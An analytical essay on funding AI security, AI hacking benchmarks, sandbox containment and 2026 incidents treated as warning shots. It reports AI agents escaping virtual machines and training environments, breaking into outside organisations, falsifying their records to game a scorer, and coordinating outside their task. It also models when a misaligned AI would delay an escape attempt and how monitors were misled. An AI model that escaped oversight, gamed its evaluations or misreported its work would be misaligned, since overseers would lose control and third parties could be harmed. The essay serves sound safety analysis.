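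Cheap AI labour can't speed up every part of security work. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that finding flaws in software does little good unless devices can already receive digitally signed updates. Organisations can also be slow to adopt a fix. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method of checking whether anyone has altered a file, had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Hardware takes even longer to change. Firewalls that can't run new ciphers have to be replaced, and secure chips and data centres take years to build, which is why Brundage would start with them.

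Suppose a system for monitoring employees costs $10 million today and will cost $1 million in two years. Waiting saves $9 million but means two years with less protection, which may be a good bargain while the models are still fairly weak. Waiting two years to start on a secure chip may save almost nothing and delays the chip by about two years. A funder who agrees with Shlegeris should therefore spend less on monitoring and more on chips, buildings and equipment for keeping good records.

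The timing argument also applies to alignment research, which AI might speed up as well. It favours working on alignment now only if AI will speed up security work more. It could well do so, because engineers can test whether a program runs with fewer permissions, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI is aligned. Barak doubts that alignment can be left to an AI scientist. He expects no clear gap between the arrival of AIs that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful AI agents, so the solutions might come too late.

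### What strict security does to research and openness

Security restrictions can also slow safety research, a loss that doesn't appear in a security budget. Redwood Research notes that very detailed restrictions annoy employees, including safety researchers, and make them less productive. Researchers who study a model's internals may need unusually direct access to its weights. Suppose a company spends $200 million a year on safety research and new access rules slow that work by 10%. The company loses $20 million worth of research every year, even if the rules cost only $10 million to introduce.

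Public measurements of this loss at AI companies are hard to find, but the American atomic bomb project is a well-known precedent. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months on their calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After the security officers let him tell them, they solved nine in three months. Secrecy also endangered workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, who didn't know that too much uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. They stored it unsafely until scientists from Los Alamos got permission to explain. These are one man's memories from three decades later, but they show how withholding information can damage safety as well as speed.

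Secrecy in AI has made it harder for outsiders to judge safety work. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private, partly because the results might help people build dangerous AIs. In 2019 Pace wrote that it sounded as if MIRI was making some progress, but that he couldn't know whether it was fast enough. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training data, and gave both competition and safety as reasons, so readers couldn't tell how much each had mattered.

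Strict security could also shut out independent evaluators. If the weights never leave an isolated building, anyone who wants to examine them directly has to work there on the company's terms. But some evaluators would be short of money even with perfect access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main body for evaluating advanced AI, has an operating budget of $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year for its work on preparing for advanced AI.

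AI developers can admit inspectors without exposing their secrets. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer Jaan Tallinn finances, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI developers. The inspections would look for dangers such as leaks and escapes from sandboxes. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested sealing an AI auditor inside tamper-proof hardware and letting it send only "all is well" or "something is wrong" once an hour. At one bit an hour, leaking even a 256-bit key would take about 11 days. Such arrangements would preserve some outside oversight, but they wouldn't let independent researchers or the public check the evidence.

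### Comparing uses of the next 10 million dollars

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that solving alignment would remove 10 points of risk, solving computer security would remove 5, and doubling the spending on either would solve 10% of it. For present spending, this example uses Manifund's figure of $1.85 billion for alignment and Gartner's $247.5 billion for security. An extra $10 million would increase alignment spending by 0.54%, which would solve 0.054% of alignment and remove 0.0054 points of risk. The table varies the assumptions about security and keeps those about alignment fixed.

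| Use of the next $10 million | Assumption | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | As above | 0.0054 points |
| Security in general | As above | 0.00002 points |
| Security in general | Solving it removes 20 points | 0.00008 points |
| Security in general | Doubled spending solves all of it | 0.0002 points |
| Neglected security work | Present spending is $100 million a year, and solving it removes 2 points | 0.02 points |
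| Neglected security work | The same, but AI would soon do three-quarters of it anyway | 0.005 points |

Security in general would remain far behind alignment even if it were four times as important or ten times as tractable. It overtakes alignment only when the funder picks work that few others pay for, such as chips that resist physical attack, even though solving this smaller problem would lower the risk by only 2 points. Alignment would draw level if yearly spending on this neglected work were $370 million, or if solving the problem lowered the risk by only 0.54 points. The neglected work leads by about 0.015 points, the same reduction that $27 million of alignment research would achieve, so it would fall behind if, as a side effect, it made safety researchers lose more than $27 million worth of work.

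The assumption about existing alignment spending matters just as much. Manifund's total includes governance, training programmes and some security work. If only $500 million of it pays for alignment research, the next $10 million spent on alignment would remove 0.02 points of risk, the same as $10 million spent on security.

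## How well barriers hold as AI systems get better at hacking

How long a barrier holds depends on how quickly AIs learn to get past it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to measure this in 2026 with simulated company networks. The models improved faster than AISI expected.

### A network attack in 32 steps

One of the simulations, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, an AI has to explore the network, break into several computers, steal passwords and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

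Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulated attack, The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, although with so few attempts the improvement could be luck. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best in a later comparison, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

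Both networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and an AI faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### How quickly a barrier ages

AISI also tracks progress on shorter hacking tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

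A doubling time gives a rough idea of how long a stronger barrier would last. Suppose engineers improve a barrier so that a human expert needs ten times as long to break it. If the length of task that AIs can manage doubles every 4.7 months, the improvement keeps them out for an extra

4.7 × log₂ 10 ≈ 4.7 × 3.3 ≈ 16 months.

The same tenfold improvement would add 27 months if the doubling time were eight months, but only ten if it were three. Sixteen months could be very valuable to alignment researchers, but the engineers would need another tenfold improvement to add sixteen more.

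AIs may be improving faster than this. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about two years. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and, on every attempt, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it came out, which would explain part of the difference, but AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the trend. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend.

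Six long tasks are a small sample, and for many of its tasks AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long a person would take instead of timing people. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may reflect little hacking skill. But it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

### A network meant to last longer

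AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The network had modern security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. The AI had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. AISI published the results on 1 December, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs:

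| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took the five hours reported in the headlines. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

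Zero Energy went from stopping every attempt to stopping none within one generation of models. A developer who tests a box only with its current model may therefore learn little about whether the box will contain the next one.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make the models refuse to hack, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. But the models had no passwords and, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, no internet access. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

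Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He also noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

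### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In tests run by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

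AISI's researchers thought the Zero Energy results supported the designation, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports more mixed results. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

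These findings are compatible, because "hardened" covers a wide range of systems and OpenAI's threshold requires success against many of them, not all. The best-defended targets still withstood attack in September, at least in Irregular's tests. Irregular's difficulty grades are only rough predictions, though, since both models did better on challenges graded Hard than on those graded Medium.

### An ordinary virtual machine fails as a box

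Some barriers are meant to keep an AI in, rather than to keep attackers out as the defences in AISI's networks do. Developers often run AI agents inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits asked a preview version of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specially trained in security, to break out of one. The model escaped repeatedly, even after he updated the host computer.

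The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) introduced the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* with the words "It won't work". But a reader quoted a passage in which Dinaburg described a second test, on Firecracker, a virtual machine program that exposes as little as possible to attack. The agent froze the computer but didn't escape. Dinaburg thought it might have escaped with more time, but still considered Firecracker a much harder target. He also recommended giving agents few permissions and limited time, watching what they do and starting each job in a fresh environment.

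The experiment is strong evidence against using a standard virtual machine to contain an AI, but weaker evidence about containment in general. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that engineers first designed virtual machines to let trusted users share a computer, and recommended using a separate computer with almost no connections. Another doubted that the agent would have escaped without access to outside research. The Astra models in Zero Energy succeeded without the internet, although they were attacking a different kind of barrier.

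A sandbox can also let in information that its builders want to keep out. AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent named AISI and identified one of the human operators. An AI that knows who is testing it could more easily behave well until the test is over.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software. In April, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in some of the world's most important software. Anthropic said progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and fix the flaws.

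Fixing has been slow. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project and found that only 202 flaws, or 0.8% of the total, were marked as fixed. The ledger listed 245 as withdrawn. Another 2,096 had reached the software's maintainers but had no confirmed fix. At about 40 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than four years to fix the flaws they already knew about.

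The ledger may leave out fixes that companies quietly made to their own products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of fixes suspicious and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, Anthropic deserves less credit, but the danger is greater, because attackers could find the same flaws without Mythos.

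Given these figures, extra funding would probably do more good if it paid people to check reports of flaws and write fixes than if it paid them to find more flaws. This is particularly true for free software maintained by volunteers.

### Who gets the AI first

Whether the same AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on who gets it first. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, a defender fixes 100 of them, and an attacker later finds ten of the original 1,000. If they search in unrelated ways, the attacker will almost certainly find flaws that the defender missed. But if both use the same AI, and it tends to find the same flaws first each time, the defender may already have fixed all ten. Having the same AI on both sides can therefore favour the defender, as long as the defender starts earlier and searches at least as hard.

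AI developers try to give defenders this head start. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offered Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders. Everyone else gets a model that refuses most harmful requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

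The head start is short because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, soon catch up. AISI found that two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The gap is wider on network simulations, but Haigh still expects open models with Astra's hacking ability during 2027. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, Australia's signals intelligence agency says that researchers using cheap open models have reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries, and that it is no longer safe to assume attackers will be many months behind.

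A head start of about half a year is enough only if people fix the flaws in time, which Glasswing's slow start makes doubtful.

### How quickly fixes spread

A finished fix protects only the users who install it, and it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. AI makes it harder for defenders to install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, although OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training.

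Long before attackers had AI, they often exploited flaws before organisations installed the fixes. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry malware used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, disrupting hospitals across England. The American government keeps a list of flaws that attackers already use. Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the flaws on that list after fixes became available.

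Suppose that half of the machines still at risk install a fix in each 55-day period. The top row of the table gives the share still open to attack when the attackers are ready, and the other rows give the same figure for faster patching:

| Time for half of the remaining machines to install the fix | Attack ready after 30 days | After 5 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 69% | 94% | 99% |
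| 10 days | 13% | 71% | 93% |
| 1 day | Almost none | 3% | 50% |

AIs that can build an attack overnight increase the risk most for organisations that now patch quickly, such as those that take ten days. Where patching is slow, most machines are exposed even to a slow attacker, so a faster AI makes the situation only somewhat worse.

The NCSC wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, preferably with automatic updates. American officials were considering cutting the deadline for federal agencies from an average of three weeks to three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. A security executive quoted there said many companies scan for flaws only once a month or once a quarter, so they wouldn't know what to patch.

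Faster updates also carry a risk. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. This was a common-cause failure, and organisations that had waited a day would have avoided it.

### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some equipment can't receive fixes because its maker has stopped supporting it or the machinery it controls can't stop for an update. If 10% of the machines in the table were like this, the share at risk would never fall below 10%, however quickly owners updated the rest. These machines matter most where an attacker needs only one vulnerable machine to get in.

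The problem is worst in some of the places where an attack would do the most harm. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, which covers the NCSC's annual report, mentions old systems in the energy industry that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Haigh advises owners to replace equipment they can't scan, patch or monitor, or to take it offline, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken into it. The NCSC also expects AI to widen the gap between rich organisations, which can afford good AI defences, and poor ones with old equipment.

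As of the summer of 2026, AI had not changed how attackers got in. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, none of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks over the previous year made a new kind of attack possible. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses, so basic precautions would have stopped many of them, whether or not the attacker used AI. All of these attacks happened before OpenAI released Astra.

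### Removing flaws before anyone finds them

The NCSC thinks finding flaws and patching them by hand can't keep pace with AI. It wants technology that prevents whole classes of flaw. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, automatically block a common kind of mistake in handling a computer's memory. Google reported that such mistakes fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as its engineers wrote more new code in these languages.

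Formal verification, which produced the proof for the seL4 kernel, goes further, and it has worked well against human attackers. In 2015 the American defence research agency DARPA let a team of hackers attack an unmanned helicopter with verified software, including seL4. They started with access to part of its computer system and had six weeks, but they failed to take over the flight controls. Researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and found hundreds of bugs in ordinary ones but none in the verified parts of one called CompCert.

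A proof that software is correct guarantees this only if the proof's assumptions are true. In 2017, researchers examined three systems for coordinating groups of computers, each with parts that had been proved correct, and found 16 bugs, all in places where the proofs relied on something unverified or on a mistaken specification. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a set of processor flaws that let one program obtain another's secret data. A correct proof about software doesn't rule out such leaks if it assumes that the hardware has none.

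Proofs also take a lot of work. The original proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, proving 30 million lines correct would take nearly 70,000 person-years, and large programs are usually harder to verify per line than small ones. AI could greatly reduce this work, since a small program can check AI-written proofs, but people would still have to write the specification.

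Proving a program correct may be worth the effort when the program is small, such as one that controls a box's only exit. Unlike a patch, a correct proof remains just as useful against a better hacker, as long as its assumptions remain true.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

For AIs like Astra, the results favour small, monitored barriers. Irregular tested evasion, which in security usually means avoiding detection, and Astra scored 52% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra improved on Sol much more at breaking in. If this pattern holds elsewhere, AIs are currently getting better at breaking through barriers faster than at hiding it, and alarms will remain useful even where barriers fail. One company's comparison of two models can't establish that, and neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had anyone responding to alarms.

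The same results can't settle whether any barrier would contain a superintelligence. People who think none would can point out that models far short of superintelligence took days to defeat a network that had taken five months to build. But few people claimed that an ordinary company network or a standard virtual machine would contain one. The argument for lasting barriers relies on ciphers, physical limits and small verified programs, none of which AISI's networks tested in isolation.

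The targets that held also give the other side little reassurance, because GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have looked just as reassuring shortly before Astra arrived. AISI's doubling times don't settle the question either. They are based on how long tasks would take a human expert, and the longest task takes 12 hours. A superintelligence might do things that no human expert could do in any amount of time. It might also get out by persuading someone, and hacking tests don't measure how often that would work.

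## Whether early failures give warning, and whether anyone acts on it

A barrier that lasts only a few months may still be worth building if its failure alerts people to something worse. A warning shot is an AI failure that people can see and survive, and that shows them a larger danger in time to act. For years people could only guess how likely warning shots were. In 2026 AIs broke into other organisations' systems several times, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Parts of the argument can now be checked against those incidents.

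### How a barrier could produce a warning

A security barrier makes an AI's misbehaviour easier to recognise, even when it doesn't prevent it. If a company lets its AI agents use the internet freely, an agent that copies a file to an outside computer may be doing ordinary work, and nobody will investigate. The same action proves that something has gone wrong if the agent is supposed to be in a sealed sandbox. A weak AI that has to break through a barrier is also likely to fail, possibly where people can see it.

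The failure is useful only if people then notice it and respond. As an illustration, suppose there is a 60% chance that some AI makes a clumsy attempt before any AI can make a good one, a 50% chance that somebody notices, and a 40% chance that the people in charge understand what they have seen and respond well. The chance that all of this happens is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12,

or 12%. If a good response would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the prospect of a warning is worth 0.6 points. Raising the last figure from 40% to 80% would double that value without making any barrier stronger.

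### An AI that can wait

A common objection is that the most dangerous AIs won't make clumsy escape attempts. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would know that a failed escape would expose it, so it would behave well until it expected to succeed. People would see failures only from weaker or more careless AIs. When those failures stopped, developers might conclude that they had solved the problem.

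Waiting has a cost, though, if the developer is going to replace the AI soon. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of escaping for good if it tries today, and a 60% chance if it waits a year. Waiting pays only if the chance that it will still be running in a year, with the same goals, is more than

0.05 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. If that chance is only 5%, waiting gives the AI a 3% chance of success, so it does better to try now, although it will almost certainly fail. An AI that plans ahead might therefore still take a poor gamble and give people a warning.

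This reply assumes that the AI doesn't expect its successor to share its goals. If there is an even chance that the next model will share them, waiting gives those goals about a 32% chance of success, and the AI does better to wait. Stronger security can also make waiting more attractive. If a new barrier cuts the chance of escaping today from 5% to 2% but leaves next year's chance unchanged, an AI that would otherwise have tried today does better to wait, and developers lose the warning that a failed attempt would have given them.

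### Failures that good defences prevent

The other objection is that good defences prevent the accidents people would learn from, and it applies even to AIs that never plan ahead. Programmers spent years fixing software that couldn't handle the year 2000, and when little went wrong that January, many people decided the danger had been exaggerated. A developer with excellent sandboxes might similarly struggle to convince a government that its models are dangerous.

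Other industries learn from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, so investigators can study collisions that aircraft narrowly avoided. AI developers could likewise record each escape attempt they block and publish the details. But people may find these attempts easier to ignore because they have no victims.

Developers can also lose warnings by using them to train their models. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company modified a detector it had built for escape attempts during training so that it wouldn't encourage the model to evade detection.

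### The breaches of 2026

The table gives the main cases, largely as the developers described them.

| What happened | When | Discovered | Made public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | September | Wider search of Anthropic's records, and a review by outsiders |
| Three Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and paused some training |
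| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; traced by OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Two-week pause in some training, and more monitoring |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during an AISI test | By early August | By early August | 4 August | Anthropic began a review |
| OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI warned the agencies |
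| An OpenAI research model got out of its training environment | 20 September | Apparently the same day | Late September | 11-day pause in training |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the Claude breaches to a mistake in setting up the tests. The company told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the evaluation partner's machines were online. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and several hundred rows of data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model identified the company as real and carried on. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified its target as real.

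AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet. The incidents on government websites were milder. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that agents found keys for retrieving Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Other agents reposted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AIs, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

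### How long the signs went unread

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report traces the problem back to 8 May, when an agent with a task it couldn't finish offline tried to reach the internet and failed. Failed attempts like this are supposed to give warning. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of them using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another.

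On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to a serious intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. They took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' passwords and restarted the hacking tests two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

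Alarms looked so valuable in the earlier calculation because each detection led the developers to stop the AI permanently. OpenAI's staff saw evidence of trouble at least three times before the break-in, but none of it led them to do that. People treated the activity as an infrastructure fault, and the leaders handling the July alert didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, told the police and published a notice on 16 July, all without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and eight weeks after its staff first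 saw agents online.

Anthropic took longer, discovering its three breaches about three months after the earliest one. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic found the breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check 141,006 test runs. It began the check on 23 July and had identified all three breaches by the next day, so the evidence was easy to find once someone looked.

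Anthropic later explained that its check had missed the January breach because the search skipped some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

A delay this long matters because the models keep improving. The January breach went unnoticed for roughly seven months. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, which means it almost triples in seven. By the time people learned what one model had done, they were already using much more capable ones.

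The delays seem to have shrunk since. OpenAI began its pause on 20 September, the day its research model got out. Better monitoring may explain this, but some of the improvement could be an illusion, because the recent breaches we know about are necessarily ones that someone found quickly. If another September breach takes seven months to discover, it won't be known until April 2027.

### What the agents were trying to do

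Whether the Hugging Face attack is a warning of an AI takeover depends partly on why the agents carried it out. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying this, two from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

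Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret code that was supposed to prove success. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

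Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that worked. In every case they saw, the written reasoning was about tricking the scorer, and they found no agent that wrote about deceiving people. The attack had faded by 12 July, partly because many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified.

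The incident is weak evidence that AIs are already trying to take over, because the agents were, as far as anyone can tell, trying to pass a test. But a takeover would use many of the same skills. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for risky experiments. Most of the agents that joined the attack understood that it was outside their task, and some others refused to take part. The records the agents falsified would also mislead a human investigator, whoever they were meant to fool.

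The incident is weak evidence about whether a capable AI would wait, because the agents existed only for a single test and had nothing to wait for. It gives some support to the idea that an AI with little to lose will gamble. The recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up the computing allowance for their task, and pointed out to at least one that it could no longer earn a score anyway. Several agents then sacrificed their own runs to get information for the rest.

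Evidence from reckless agents can't show that patient ones don't exist. A patient AI in the same test would have left Hugging Face alone, and its transcript would look like that of an agent that refused for good reasons.

An AI's motives can be hard to infer from what it writes, as Anthropic found. In July the company described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point partway through the incident and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Clearer evidence hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the breaches to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards carrying on.

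It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between models or attempts to avoid oversight. But the biased reasoning did mislead one of Anthropic's new monitors, which looks for dangerous behaviour after the fact. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript past it, the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets weren't real and didn't flag the transcript. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

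METR wants independent investigators to routinely examine the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The study of the Hugging Face attack was much narrower, covering about a week of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though the investigators say they noted every important removal.

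### What companies and governments did

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and it slowed down afterwards. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and, according to *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August. The attack was not its only reason to pause, since it also had early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking.

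OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. Monitors now have to cover every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If they raise a top-priority alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the people on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

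Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading AI developers to reveal a pause over such attacks. By 31 August its hacking tests and most of its training had resumed under new rules, such as real-time monitoring and a check that each task can be solved, but some of the riskiest training was still on hold. Anthropic also said that many of its employees and some of its leaders had signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate on the pace of AI progress.

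OpenAI paused again in September. Condon connects the decision to the incidents on government websites, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's report linked the pause to the escape on 20 September, when the company's kill switch also failed. The second explanation fits the dates better, because the pause began five days before OpenAI disclosed the website incidents. Reuters reported soon afterwards, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. If so, the company gave up a release without waiting for the model to harm anyone.

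Governments did less. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers at the end of that month, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump had also agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

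Some people who took the attack seriously wanted governments to do something other than slow AI down. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that pauses, kill switches and limits on who may use a model are futile, because freely available models will soon have the same abilities. Schneier wants policy to concentrate on defence and give defenders the best AIs. A visible failure can persuade people that a danger is real, but they may still disagree about whether to build better barriers, harden everything else or stop developing AI.

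### What had lasted by December

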